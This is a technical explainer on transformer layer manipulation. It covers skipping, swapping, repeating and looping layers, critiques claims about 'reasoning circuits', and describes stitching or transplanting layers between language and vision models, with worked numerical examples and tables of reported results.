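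Using neurons requires no additional training and introduces no reconstruction error, but it can leave much more to read. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 expert neurons per token in every layer, whereas the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features in all layers combined. The neurons preserved the model's predictions far better, however, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them.

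This problem may be worse in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold.

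## Running a layer at another depth or more than once

Researchers can leave out a layer, run it at another depth or run it twice, and then measure how the model's predictions change. Unlike replacing an MLP with a transcoder, this needs no training, because a model's layers all take in and return vectors of the same length.

### Four tests

Suppose a stream enters two layers as (4, 0, 0). Layer A adds half of the first coordinate to the second, and layer B adds three quarters of the first coordinate to the third. The stream normally leaves as (4, 2, 3).

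| Test | Question | Layers that run | Result | Distance from normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping | Does the model need A? | B | (4, 0, 3) | 2 |
| Replacement | Can B stand in for A? | B, B | (4, 0, 6) | 3.6 |
| Interchange | Does the order matter? | B, A | (4, 2, 3) | 0 |
| Repetition | Does a second pass through A help? | A, A, B | (4, 4, 3) | 2 |

Layers A and B pass the interchange test perfectly even though they do different things. Replacing A with B does more damage than skipping A, because it removes A's contribution and also adds B's twice. When a layer is repeated, the distance from the original output is not very informative, since the second pass is meant to change the output. Only a task score can show whether the change is an improvement.

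### Skipping and reordering the middle layers

Early experiments suggested that removing a single layer usually does little damage. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), deleting any single layer except the first barely raised perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped adjacent ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Deeper models were more robust.

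In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered many layers at once, mainly in the 32-layer version of Llama 2 and the 24-layer BERT-Large. In each test they left the first and last few layers unchanged and altered all the layers between them, widening the altered stretch from one layer to almost the whole network.

| What ran in the middle | Effect on average benchmark performance |
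|---|---|
| Nothing | Gradual decline |
| All layers in parallel on the same input, outputs averaged | Slower decline than with nothing |
| The original layers in reverse | Slower still |
| The original layers in random order | Among the slowest declines |
| The parallel version, three times in a row | Among the slowest declines |
| Copies of the centre layer | Fastest decline, down to the level of guessing |

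A stack of copies can do badly, as in the last row, even if the model tolerates losing its middle layers or running them in any order. In the toy example, A and B use the same coordinates in the same way, so each can work with the stream in either order, but they write different things. Filling the middle with copies of one layer discards all the other layers' updates, as skipping does, and also adds one layer's update many times. Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that the middle layers share a representation but perform different functions.

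They also cite the high cosine similarity between states in the middle of the network as evidence of a shared representation, but residual addition alone makes such states similar. The reordering results are better evidence, because running layers in the wrong order worked better than skipping them. The Llama results are also easier to interpret than the BERT results, because the standard BERT test includes fine-tuning, which lets the altered model adapt.

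The parallel version has a simpler explanation than the one its designers offer. They suggest that some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input, so further passes give them another chance. But averaging the outputs of M layers gives

h + (g₁(h) + … + g_M(h)) / M

which shrinks every update by a factor of M. If three layers would add 3, 6 and 9 to a coordinate, the average adds 6 instead of 18, and three passes bring the total back to 18 if the updates stay the same. This would also explain why the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers.

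### Why mathematics suffers most

Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell faster than most others in nearly every variant. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on layer order because each layer takes the previous layer's intermediate result as input. Scores on science questions from the ARC benchmark also fell steeply, which fits this explanation.

The format of the test could produce much of this pattern. A model has to write out a GSM8K solution, and one wrong number can make the final answer wrong. If damage lowers the reliability of each step from 99% to 95%, the chance of getting twenty steps right falls from 82% to 36%, while a question that takes one step loses only four percentage points. Skipping layers also lowered GSM8K scores sharply, even though the remaining layers stayed in their original order. The experiments therefore show that performance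 on mathematics is fragile without establishing that layer order is the main reason.

### What counts as an equivalent layer

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compares replacement and interchange directly. Let P be the original model's next-token distribution, P[i←j] the distribution when layer i has layer j's weights, and P[i↔j] the distribution when the two layers trade places. Averaging over a set of prompts, the two distances are

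replacement(i, j) = max( mean KL(P ‖ P[i←j]), mean KL(P ‖ P[j←i]) )

interchange(i, j) = mean KL(P ‖ P[i↔j])

The replacement measure takes the larger of two values because replacing layer 4 with layer 5 may work better than replacing layer 5 with layer 4. The interchange measure needs only one value because swapping the two layers is the same operation in either order.

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, which form 276 pairs. Garcia calls a pair strongly similar if its replacement distance is below 0.05, and 18 pairs qualify. Another 80 fall between 0.05 and 0.10. The closest pair, layers 4 and 5 (counting from zero), has a distance of 0.036, although the distance reaches 0.25 on one prompt. Every pair that includes the first or last layer has a distance above 2.

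Removing a layer still raised perplexity even when the layer was similar to another one. Removing layer 5 raised it by 5.1%, and removing layer 15, which is in none of the ten most similar pairs, raised it by 5.4%. Removing layers 5, 13 and 15 together raised it by 22.3%, more than the 17% sum of their separate increases.

In larger models, the two distances can give conflicting results. In Qwen3-8B, layers 25 and 26 have an interchange distance of 0.056 and a replacement distance of 0.334. By Garcia's thresholds, the layers are similar on the first measure and clearly different on the second, so whether two layers count as equivalent depends on the test used.

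Garcia then used each distance to choose layers for removal.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest replacement distance | 0.171 | 0.005 |
| Smallest interchange distance | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| Rise in perplexity, three layers chosen by interchange | 10.2% | 40.3% |
| Rise in perplexity, three layers chosen by replacement | 48.1% | 39.1% |
| Rise in perplexity, one random set of three layers | 17.2% | 40.4% |

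On Qwen3-8B, choosing which layers to remove by interchange distance did much less damage. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two distances selected different layers (24 to 26 and 9 to 11), but removing either set did equal damage, even though interchange distances were smaller for every adjacent pair. A gap between the two distances therefore doesn't reliably predict a gap in the damage from removal.

On Llama, neither distance did noticeably better than one random set of layers. On Qwen3-8B, the 10.2% comes from a version of the method restricted to layers 15 to 21. Without that restriction, interchange selected layers 17, 21 and 26, with a degradation of 15.3%, only slightly below that of the random set. The clearest result is that replacement selected layers poorly on Qwen3-8B.

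Replacement had nevertheless better predicted how much removing a single layer harms the model. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B with few samples, the rank correlation between pair distance and this harm was 0.78 for replacement and 0.62 for interchange. A ranking that is good overall can still be wrong at the very top, and only the top matters when choosing three layers. In GPT-2 Medium the correlation for replacement was −0.23, which means that closer pairs tended to be more harmful to remove. Garcia cites this result as evidence that they are less harmful.

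Two layers can trade places even if each depends on the other's output. This invalidates Garcia's further argument that neither layer in an interchangeable pair depends much on the other, so the weaker one is safe to remove. Suppose one layer multiplies a number by 1.5 and another doubles it. Starting from 2, the result is 6 in either order, with an intermediate value of 3 or 4. Each layer adds 1 more when it runs second than when it runs first, so the layers interact, but equally in both directions. Interchange measures only the difference between the two interactions.

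Averaging the weights of two layers is a stricter test, and even the closest pair fails it. Merging layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium into one averaged layer raised perplexity by 677%, while removing layer 5 raised it by 5.1%. One possible reason is that two layers can compute the same function with their neurons in different orders. Suppose two MLPs each have one neuron that copies the first coordinate and one that copies the second, but in opposite orders. Averaging their weights gives two identical neurons that mix the coordinates, so an input of (2, 0) produces (1, 1) instead of (2, 0).

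Perplexity can also understate the harm of removing a layer. Removing layer 17 from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by only 2.5%. The model kept about 96% of its accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks, but only 75% of its accuracy on LAMBADA, which requires the exact last word of a passage. LAMBADA involves no arithmetic, so this result supports the idea that something other than reasoning makes tests requiring exact output fragile.

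### Why a plain second pass usually hurts

Repeating a block of layers makes a model deeper without adding weights, but plain repetition rarely improves performance. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran every possible block of Gemma 2 2B three times and tested each version on WinoGrande, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. Every version scored below the original. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) report that repeating seven middle layers of Qwen3-8B cut its score on competition mathematics from 76.3% to 54.0%.

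The layers after the block expect a stream that has passed through it once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, therefore take K smaller steps in place of K full ones:

h ← h + g(h)/K, repeated K times

Here g is the update of the whole block. Suppose the block halves its input, so that g(h) = −h/2. Starting from 8, one normal pass gives 4 and two full passes give 2. Two half-steps go from 8 to 6 and then to 4.5, which is much closer than 2 to the 4 that the later layers normally receive. The method can bring the result closer still by averaging it with the output of the normal pass.

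The justification for this method is that a layer can be treated as one coarse step in solving the differential equation dh/dt = g(h), which smaller steps solve more accurately. In the example, the exact solution is 4.85, but the later layers were trained on 4, so a more accurate solution moves the stream away from that value. This explains why small steps do less harm than full passes, but it isn't a reason to expect an improvement.

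The measured improvements are small. In Qwen3-1.7B, looping four middle layers raised the average over 16 tasks by 0.55 percentage points, while looping six lowered it by 0.82. The largest gain Chen, Li and colleagues report is 2.64 points, for Qwen3-4B on a hard multiple-choice test. The gains are largest on tests of knowledge, which does not fit well with the idea that repetition mainly provides extra reasoning.

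### CircuitProbe and the search for reasoning circuits

Others have claimed much larger gains from plain repetition of the right block. Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, calls such blocks reasoning circuits. Finding one by trial takes hours on a GPU, because each candidate has to be tested on a benchmark. CircuitProbe predicts the location in about five minutes from 10 to 50 short texts.

CircuitProbe measures the length of each layer's update, among other statistics, and then gives every block of neighbouring layers two scores. The stability score is high where update lengths level off after changing sharply in the first layers. If the first layers' updates have lengths of 40, 12, 5, 5.2 and 4.9, the stable stretch begins at the third layer. The anomaly score is high for blocks with unusually large updates that vary between texts. CircuitProbe rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 and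 ranks each block by the higher one.

In all nine models that Panuganti examined, the stability score peaked in roughly the first quarter of the network and the anomaly score peaked near the end. The stable block was in the same place in all four languages tested, and whether or not the texts involved reasoning. Because its location did not depend on reasoning in the texts, the score cannot be used to distinguish a reasoning block from any other stable stretch of layers, although Panuganti interprets the result as a sign that reasoning circuits are a fixed part of a model's structure.

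In the best-known result, duplicating the block at layers 2 to 5 of Mistral-7B raised its score on a set of reasoning questions from 29.4% to 70.6%, the best of 12 blocks tried. Both percentages are multiples of 1/17, as are the other reasoning scores reported for these tests, which suggests that the set had only 17 questions. If so, the model went from 5 correct answers to 12. Even if it lost none of its earlier correct answers, a gain of seven would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time for one block, and up to 19% of the time for the best of 12.

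The predictions also don't quite match the best-performing blocks. For Qwen2.5-7B, Panuganti describes the best block, layers 3 to 6, as CircuitProbe's top stability prediction, but the list of predictions for all nine models gives layers 6 to 11. The last number in each range is the layer after the block, so the two blocks share no layers. For Phi-4, the known block ranked sixth of 114. Phi-4 is also not an independent test, because Panuganti designed the scores after studying where known circuits lie.

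A broader test used 250 questions on mathematics, cause and effect, logic and dates.

| Model | Original | With repeated block | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

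Mistral's large gain on the small set became a loss on the 250 questions. Panuganti suggests that repetition strengthens specific reasoning skills while disrupting broader ones, such as following instructions. But most of the 250 questions also require reasoning, so the simpler conclusion is that the gain did not generalize. TinyLlama's gain of 25 answers is too large to dismiss as noise. However, the scoring accepted any response that contained the expected answer, so a change in how much the model writes could also raise the score.

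### Does a shift of one layer matter?

Panuganti states that moving the repeated block by a single layer removes the benefit. The sweeps on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B cannot show this, because the block moved five layers at a time. In the nearest comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, moving the block from layers 3–6 to layers 8–11 lowered the reasoning score from 100% to 94.1%, a difference of one answer out of 17.

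Finer sweeps show a more gradual pattern. Sukthanker and Cameron moved a seven-layer window through Qwen3-8B two layers at a time, using small steps instead of full repetition. Windows starting in the first seven layers broke the model, those starting at layers 8 to 16 helped, and later ones had no effect or did harm. *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026) reports a one-layer shift in the video generator LongLive. Moving a seven-block window from blocks 11–17 to 12–18 improved two quality measures, while an earlier window was best on a third. A small shift can change the results, but the best position depends on the measure, and there is no sign of a sharp boundary.

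### Searching without fooling oneself

Trying many blocks and reporting the best one will usually show a gain, even if no block helps. The result is informative only if the chosen block also does well on tasks that were not used to choose it.

| Study and model | Blocks considered | Basis for the choice | Result on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panuganti, Mistral-7B | 12 | Small reasoning set | −5.6 points on 250 questions |
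| Lys and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Every start and end layer | WinoGrande | +1.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 1.2 |
| Sukthanker and Cameron, Qwen3-8B | 2,016 settings | Perplexity on held-out text | +2.0 on GSM8K, +0.6 on MATH-500 |
| Chen, Li and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | One, fixed in advance | Best depth in other models | +0.2 to +1.1 on eight tasks |

The last three rows use gentler methods than plain repetition. Lys and colleagues average the results of successive passes. As a control, they replace the change from looping with random noise of the same size. The noise generally did worse than the loops, so the block contributes something, but most of the gains were within the margin of error. Neither of the table's gains on Qwen3-8B was statistically significant. The last row is the most convincing because nobody searched for the block on that model and all eight scores rose.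 Still, one of those gains, 0.22 points on the science test GPQA, is only one extra correct answer out of 448.

A search for loops can mislead even when it doesn't use benchmarks. Sukthanker and Cameron first searched Qwen3-1.7B for the loop that most reduced perplexity on held-out text and found one that lowered it by 17.1%. But the model was overconfident, and making its predictions less extreme lowered perplexity by 27.4% without any loop. When both versions were corrected this way, the looped model's perplexity was 12.2% worse than the original's. The looped model also solved 59.2% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 68.2% for the original. They therefore made the best such correction to each candidate before comparing them.

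A search can also run separately for each question, as in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025), which looks for layers to skip, repeat or rearrange. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) points out that this search had access to the correct answer. With four options per question, ten independent random guesses would include the right one 94% of the time. Such a search shows that some sequence of layers leads to the correct answer, but not that the model could have found that sequence without access to the answer. Later methods provide a fairer test by training a separate predictor to choose the sequence.

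Even a real gain may have little to do with reasoning. Sukthanker and Cameron also fine-tuned models with and without a loop on the same data. Only the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, benefited from the loop, which raised its score on two mathematics benchmarks from 44.2% to 48.3%. This model lost some points because it often ran out of space before answering. A rule that made it stop reasoning and answer in time raised the version without a loop to 54%. With the rule applied to both versions, the looped one still scored higher, at 57.3% to 54.8%. In Qwen3-8B, light training with the loop in place brought the looped model to within one point of an identically trained model without it. After such training, loops at other depths or in a random arrangement did about as well on the main benchmarks.

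This evidence does not justify calling any of these blocks a reasoning circuit. The name implies that a particular block performs reasoning, so repeating it should help on new reasoning problems more than repeating other blocks does, and more than it helps on tests of knowledge.

### Models that grew by copying layers

Repeating layers works better in models whose training prepared them for it. Some developers save computation by starting with a shallow network and repeatedly duplicating its middle layers during training, after which the copies change separately. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared these depth-grown models with ordinary models and with looped models, which run the same layers several times throughout training.

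The table shows results for three models with 1.7 billion parameters and one looped model with half as many distinct layers. All four run 24 layers per token. The reasoning tasks are simple exercises such as copying words or tracking the value of a variable.

| Model | Accuracy on simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.6% |
| Grown by duplicating the middle block (MIDAS) | 40.9% |
| Grown by duplicating the exact middle layers (LIDAS) | 48.0% |
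| Looped, with four separate layers at each end | 39.9% |

The grown and looped models also resemble each other internally. In both, the size of the attention updates rises and falls in a four-layer cycle, the same length as the duplicated or looped block. Both rely more on their late layers than the ordinary model does.

Kapl and colleagues then repeated a four-layer middle block in the finished models without further training. This raised the grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task by up to a factor of two, while the ordinary model rarely improved. One extra pass gave most of the benefit, and more than two often reduced it. Copies of one layer ruined Llama 2's performance, so whether middle layers can be repeated without harm seems to depend on how the model was trained.

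The order of layers still matters when weights are shared. In a model that ran the same four layers six times, swapping a single layer did far more damage than in the ordinary or grown models. Giving the looped model unshared layers at the beginning and end restored its robustness. The four layers in a loop still perform different steps, and each step has to prepare the stream for the next.

Training with the extra pass helped both kinds of model. During a final stage of training on mathematical text, looping layers 8 to 11 raised the ordinary model's GSM8K score from 10.6% to 12.6% and the LIDAS model's from 13.3% to 17.4%. The looped and unlooped versions trained on the same text, but the looped versions used more computation per token.

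## Moving a layer into a different model

A layer moved to another depth of its own model still receives vectors of the right length, and its new neighbours use many of the same directions. Neither is guaranteed in a different model. The table lists what must match between the donor model, which supplies the layer, and the model that receives it.

| Property | What goes wrong if it differs | Usual remedy |
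|---|---|---|
| Width of the stream | The vector doesn't fit the layer's matrices | A map between the two widths |
| Directions that carry each piece of information | The layer reads and writes the wrong information | A learned map before and after the layer |
| Normalization statistics | Some coordinates arrive too large, too small or off-centre | Rescaling to the donor's usual mean and spread |
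| Position encoding | Attention scores reflect the wrong distances | Supplying the donor's encoding, or training the other parts to work without it |
| Tokenizer | The same position holds different text in the two models | Choosing models that share a tokenizer, or matching tokens by their characters |

Of these, only a difference in width reliably causes an error message.

### Same information, different directions

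Suppose a donor model's residual stream has two coordinates. The first is large when the text mentions France, and the second raises the score of "Paris". One layer adds the first coordinate to the second, so its update is g(x, y) = (0, x). If the text mentions France, the stream might enter the layer as (3, 0) and leave as (3, 3).

The receiving model stores the same information, but rotated by 90 degrees. The rotation R takes the donor's (x, y) to (−y, x), so text that gives (3, 0) in the donor gives (0, 3) in the receiving model. The transplanted layer reads a first coordinate of 0 and adds nothing. Its weights are intact, and it would still pass a test that replays the donor's recorded inputs.

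To repair the transplant, we turn the stream back into the donor's coordinates before the layer and turn the update forward again afterwards:

new update = R g(R⁻¹h)

Rotating the receiving model's (0, 3) back into the donor's coordinates gives (3, 0). The layer then returns (0, 3), which becomes (−3, 0) in the receiving model's coordinates. Adding this to the receiving model's stream gives (−3, 3), which is the donor's (3, 3) after rotation. If the layer has a normalization, it belongs after the map into the donor's coordinates and before the map back, because its learned scale applies to the donor's coordinates.

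In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in magnitude. A layer moved into another model without a map between the two streams can therefore detect very little of what it was trained to detect. For real models, nobody knows this map in advance, so researchers have to estimate one from recorded activations, and an exact map may not exist.

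### Joining the front of one model to the back of another

Most experiments transplant many layers at once. In stitching, a researcher runs the first layers of model A, applies a learned map, and continues with the later layers of model B. Stitching requires one map instead of two, because everything after the join stays in B's coordinates. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) describes joining models of different sizes from the same family, which share a tokenizer and training data.

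To choose the depths, they fixed a layer in the smaller model and used SVCCA to find the layer in the larger one whose activations correlated best with it. SVCCA reduces each layer's activations to their main directions, then finds the combinations of those directions that correlate most strongly over the same tokens. The best match for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small was layer 10 of GPT-2 Medium.

They then recorded both streams on the same text and trained two affine maps (a matrix plus a constant vector), one "up" to the larger model and one "down" to the smaller. For streams a and b at the same token, the loss is

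‖up(a) − b‖² + ‖down(b) − a‖² + α‖down(up(a)) − a‖² + α‖up(down(b)) − b‖²

The last two terms push each map toward inverting the other. The up map from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium has 768 × 1,024 + 1,024 = 787,456 parameters. Neither model's weights change.

Finally, they ran the joined models on web text and measured the average loss per token. In the table, A is the smaller model of each pair, and "A to B" means that the text enters A and the prediction comes from B.

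| Pair | A alone | B alone | A to B | B to A | A to B and back | B to A and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues describe the predictions as close to the originals and suggest that the smaller model limits the result. This fits GPT-2 Small joined to GPT-2 Medium, whose loss is within 0.01 of GPT-2 Small's. But all six one-way combinations have a higher loss than either of the models they join. Starting in Gemma 2B and finishing in Gemma 9B gives a perplexity of 26.6, compared with 12.4 and 10.6 for the two models alone.

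The return trips degrade performance much less, but they are weaker evidence that the models share a representation, because no layer of the other model runs on the mapped vectors. A map that sent A's stream into arbitrary directions of a wider stream would score perfectly if it were paired with a map that reversed it.

The same maps can move analysis tools between models. To use a sparse autoencoder from the small model on the large one, Chen and colleagues map the large model's stream down, apply the autoencoder and map the result up. Because the maps are affine, the three steps can be combined into a single new autoencoder. Starting training from this autoencoder instead of random weights saved 30% to 50% of the computation needed to train a good autoencoder for the larger Pythia model. Features that respond to sentence structure transferred more consistently than features that respond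 to meaning. One GPT-2 feature that reduces a later head's attention to the first token kept that role in the larger model, but could also increase that attention there.

### Other ways to choose depths and train the map

*KLAS* (2026) joins two models at depths where probes decode similar next-token distributions from both. For Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, one such combination scored 0.593 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers, compared with 0.576 for a slightly larger model joined by layer count. Both combined models were fine-tuned for ten epochs after joining, which could have repaired a poor fit, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the layers matched before fine-tuning.

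A map can also match the two streams closely at the join and still give poor predictions, because later layers may amplify the remaining errors. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of training the map, using two frozen 24-layer image models. They trained it to match the streams at the join, to match the receiving model's final features, or to predict the labels in an image-classification task.

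| Training of the map | Accuracy, joined at layer 2 |
|---|---|
| Match the streams at the join | 49.4% |
| Match the final features | 51.4% |
| Learn the task from labels | 25.1% |
| Match the final features, then learn the task | 51.7% |

The two original models scored 46.7% and 53.5% with simple classifiers on their outputs. Mai and colleagues attribute the failure of label training to the many frozen layers between the map and the labels. Label training reached 68.6% at layer 22, where there are few frozen layers in between. So when an early join fails, the cause may be a badly trained map rather than incompatible layers.

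### Models that trained separately

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, tried affine maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, which come from different companies and have different tokenizers. They paired each token in one model with the token in the other that ended at the same character or, if there was none, at the next possible character. They fitted a map on 4,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, then passed the mapped vectors to the receiving model's output head (its unembedding matrix).

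| Depth of the mapped vectors | Qwen to Llama | Llama to Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter, one half and three quarters | 0% | 0% |
| One block before the end | 67% | 0% |
| After the last block | 70% | 58% |

On the same 100 test questions, Qwen alone scored 70% and Llama alone 58%, so at the last block the joined system did as well as the model that processed the question. By then that model has computed its answer, and the other model's head only has to turn it into a letter. Gorbett and Jana likewise conclude that the models share a late output space but not necessarily any reasoning. The exact scores are uncertain, since the same Llama-to-Qwen combination scored 48% in their main comparison.

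The zeros at earlier depths may come partly from the test, which seems to skip the receiving model's remaining layers. An output head predicts poorly from middle-layer vectors even in its own model. Gorbett and Jana also report that the maps fitted the training pairs to about 10⁻¹² at every depth. With 1.55 million pairs and about 4,000 adjustable numbers per output coordinate, that fit would be possible only if the two streams were almost exactly linear functions of each other. The figure more likely measures how precisely the software solved the equations.

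In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) ran the remaining layers and got results from joins in the middle. They connected a Pythia model to RWKV, a recurrent model that keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of attending to every token. On ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option science questions, Pythia alone scored 65.3% and RWKV alone 61.8%. Seventeen layers of Pythia followed by fifteen of RWKV scored 57.5%, and an affine map did equally well at this depth. Going from RWKV to Pythia, the affine map scored only 34.8%, while a small non-linear network reached 48.6%.

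They also sent Pythia's stream straight to Pythia's own output head after only five layers, and accuracy was 26.8%, close to chance. With RWKV's last 27 layers in between, accuracy was 62.2%.

The three studies differ in several conditions at once:

| | Chen and colleagues | Kotama and colleagues | Gorbett and Jana, depth test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Two sizes from one family | A transformer and a recurrent model | Transformers from two families |
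| Tokenizer and pretraining text | Shared | Shared | Different |
| Width of the stream | Different | Same | Different |
| What follows the map | Remaining layers | Remaining layers | Output head |
| Joins before the last two layers | Work, with losses | Work, with losses | Fail |

The finding that only the last one or two layers align therefore applies to one pair of models and one way of decoding. Shared training text, a shared tokenizer or the extra layers could each explain why the other joins worked.

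Gorbett and Jana compared tokenizers across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters. They found a correlation of 0.90 between the quality of the generated text and how often the two tokenizers put the same token at the same position. Pairs that produced good text matched at 67% of positions or more, while pairs that failed matched at 24% or less, and the correlation mostly reflects the gap between these two groups. Some of the failures involved Gemma models, which may differ from the others in more than their tokenizer.

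A map can also depend heavily on the text used to train it. Kotama and colleagues trained theirs only on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. A model made of five Pythia layers followed by 27 RWKV layers had a perplexity of 3.85 on Alpaca, close to RWKV's own 3.42. On Wikipedia text, its perplexity was 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV and 16.2 for Pythia. An affine map fitted to the Wikipedia text lowered the perplexity to 21.7, so much of the increase came from the map and not from incompatible layers.

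### Transplanting single blocks without a map

A block from one model fits into another without conversion if the two models have the same architecture and tokenizer. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) used this compatibility in a study of whether models trained on computer code resemble the human brain's response to language. The models had GPT-2 Small's architecture and were trained on English children's stories, Python, C, assembly or machine code. Each model's score was the correlation between recorded brain responses to sentences and the responses predicted from the model's activations. On the main set of sentences, models trained on English averaged 0.122 and those trained on code averaged 0.069.

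Parra copied one block at a time, or just the embeddings, from an English model into each of four code models, then measured the effect at every block after the change. This gave 90 measurements per receiving model. Only two of the 360 measurements changed significantly, both in the machine-code model and in opposite directions.

Moving single blocks into a different model had almost no effect, but Parra warns that this cannot show that single blocks carry nothing, because each block received inputs with different coordinates and normalization statistics from those it was trained on. The measurement may also be insensitive, since the prediction uses the whole residual stream, most of which comes from unchanged parts of the model.

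Larger transplants point to the same mismatch. When all twelve English blocks were placed on top of a code model's embeddings, the score at the tenth block was about 0.07 in three models and −0.01 in the assembly model, compared with 0.114 in the English donor. When Parra also copied the donor's embeddings, the first four English blocks were enough to reach 0.114, even though the next six blocks still came from the code model. Those six blocks may not have processed the English information, since the residual connection would carry it past them.

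### A language-model block in a vision model

In *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023) moved a block from a language model into an image classifier. They attached the last block of LLaMA-7B to the end of a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes each patch like a token. A trainable linear layer on each side of the block converted between the two models' widths. They removed LLaMA's causal mask and position encoding, kept the block's weights frozen, and trained everything else from scratch.

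Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, rose from 72.1% to 73.2% for the smallest vision model, from 80.1% to 80.7% for the middle one and from 80.6% to 81.7% for the largest. The block also helped models recognize actions in videos and answer questions about images. Results on three-dimensional shapes were mixed, and were slightly worse in two of the six comparisons.

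The added linear layers might explain these gains by themselves, so Pang and colleagues ran several controls on the middle-sized model.

| Added to the vision model | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.1% |
| Frozen LLaMA block between trained linear layers | 80.7% |
| Trained linear layers with a simple non-linear step between them | 80.4% |
| LLaMA block that trained with everything else | 78.9% |
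| Random block that trained with everything else | 76.9% |

The added linear layers without LLaMA had the same number of trainable parameters and gave half the gain. The LLaMA block accounts for the other 0.3 percentage points, or about 150 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Results on other tasks are better evidence that the block helps. For example, when predicting the movement of vehicles, the average error at the end of the path was 1.10 for the original model, 1.08 with LLaMA and 1.16 with the added layers alone.

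The random-block control doesn't isolate the effect of LLaMA's weights, because the random block was trained while the LLaMA block stayed frozen. The 3.8-point gap between them therefore combines the effects of the weights and of freezing them. When both blocks were trained, LLaMA's weights had an advantage of 2.0 points. A frozen random block with newly trained linear layers would be the closest match to the main experiment.

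Pang and colleagues suggest that the LLaMA block acts as a filter, picking out informative patches and amplifying their effect on the prediction. In models with the block, the patches with the largest activations overlapped more with the object in the photograph than in the ordinary vision model. But the classifier's input is a separate summary token, not the patches. Their equation linking the patches to that token is exact only if the block and both linear layers together form a linear map, and a transformer block is nonlinear. They acknowledge that the hypothesis doesn't explain what different layers contribute or how the vision model learns to work with the frozen block.

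### Telling the donor's contribution from the adapter's

When a transplant succeeds with a trained adapter (a map or any other added connecting layer), the success may be due to the adapter. A transplant without an adapter may fail because the models are mismatched. Several controls help separate these explanations.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The adapter alone, with as many trainable parameters | Whether the added training explains the gain |
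| A frozen random block with its own trained adapter | Whether the donor's learned weights matter |
| A same-model transplant through the same kind of adapter | How much the adapter itself adds or destroys |
| The receiving model with the transplanted part left out | Whether that part contributes anything |
| Mismatched pairs of tokens | Whether the map predicts the right vector for each token or just typical values |

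A random block needs its own adapter, because an adapter trained for the donor's directions would put it at a disadvantage. The adapters in all these comparisons should also be trained on the same data for the same number of steps.

In Kotama and colleagues' same-model control, passing Pythia's stream through the adapter and back into Pythia after 25 layers lowered its ARC-Easy score from 65.3% to 59.4%. Replacing those 25 layers with RWKV's lowered it further, to 47.0%. About a third of the total fall therefore occurred without any change of model. Some of the rest is due to RWKV being the weaker model on this test, rather than to incompatibility.

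The same control can support a claim of success. Mai and colleagues' best joined models reached about 72%, far above the two originals, but their maps had learned the classification task. The researchers therefore trained an identical map inside each original model in the same way. The joined models still did better than these controls at every depth tested, so combining the two models improved performance beyond what the map could achieve alone.

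Even when stitching works, the two models may not compute in the same way. Kotama and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues (2025), who successfully stitched together networks trained on images and on recordings of birdsong. Grant (2025) points out in *Model Alignment Search* that a stitching map can use parts of the donor's activations that have no effect on the donor's own behaviour. Suppose a donor stores a copy of the same number in each of two coordinates, but its later layers use only the first. A map that passes on the second copy could still make the receiving model work perfectly.

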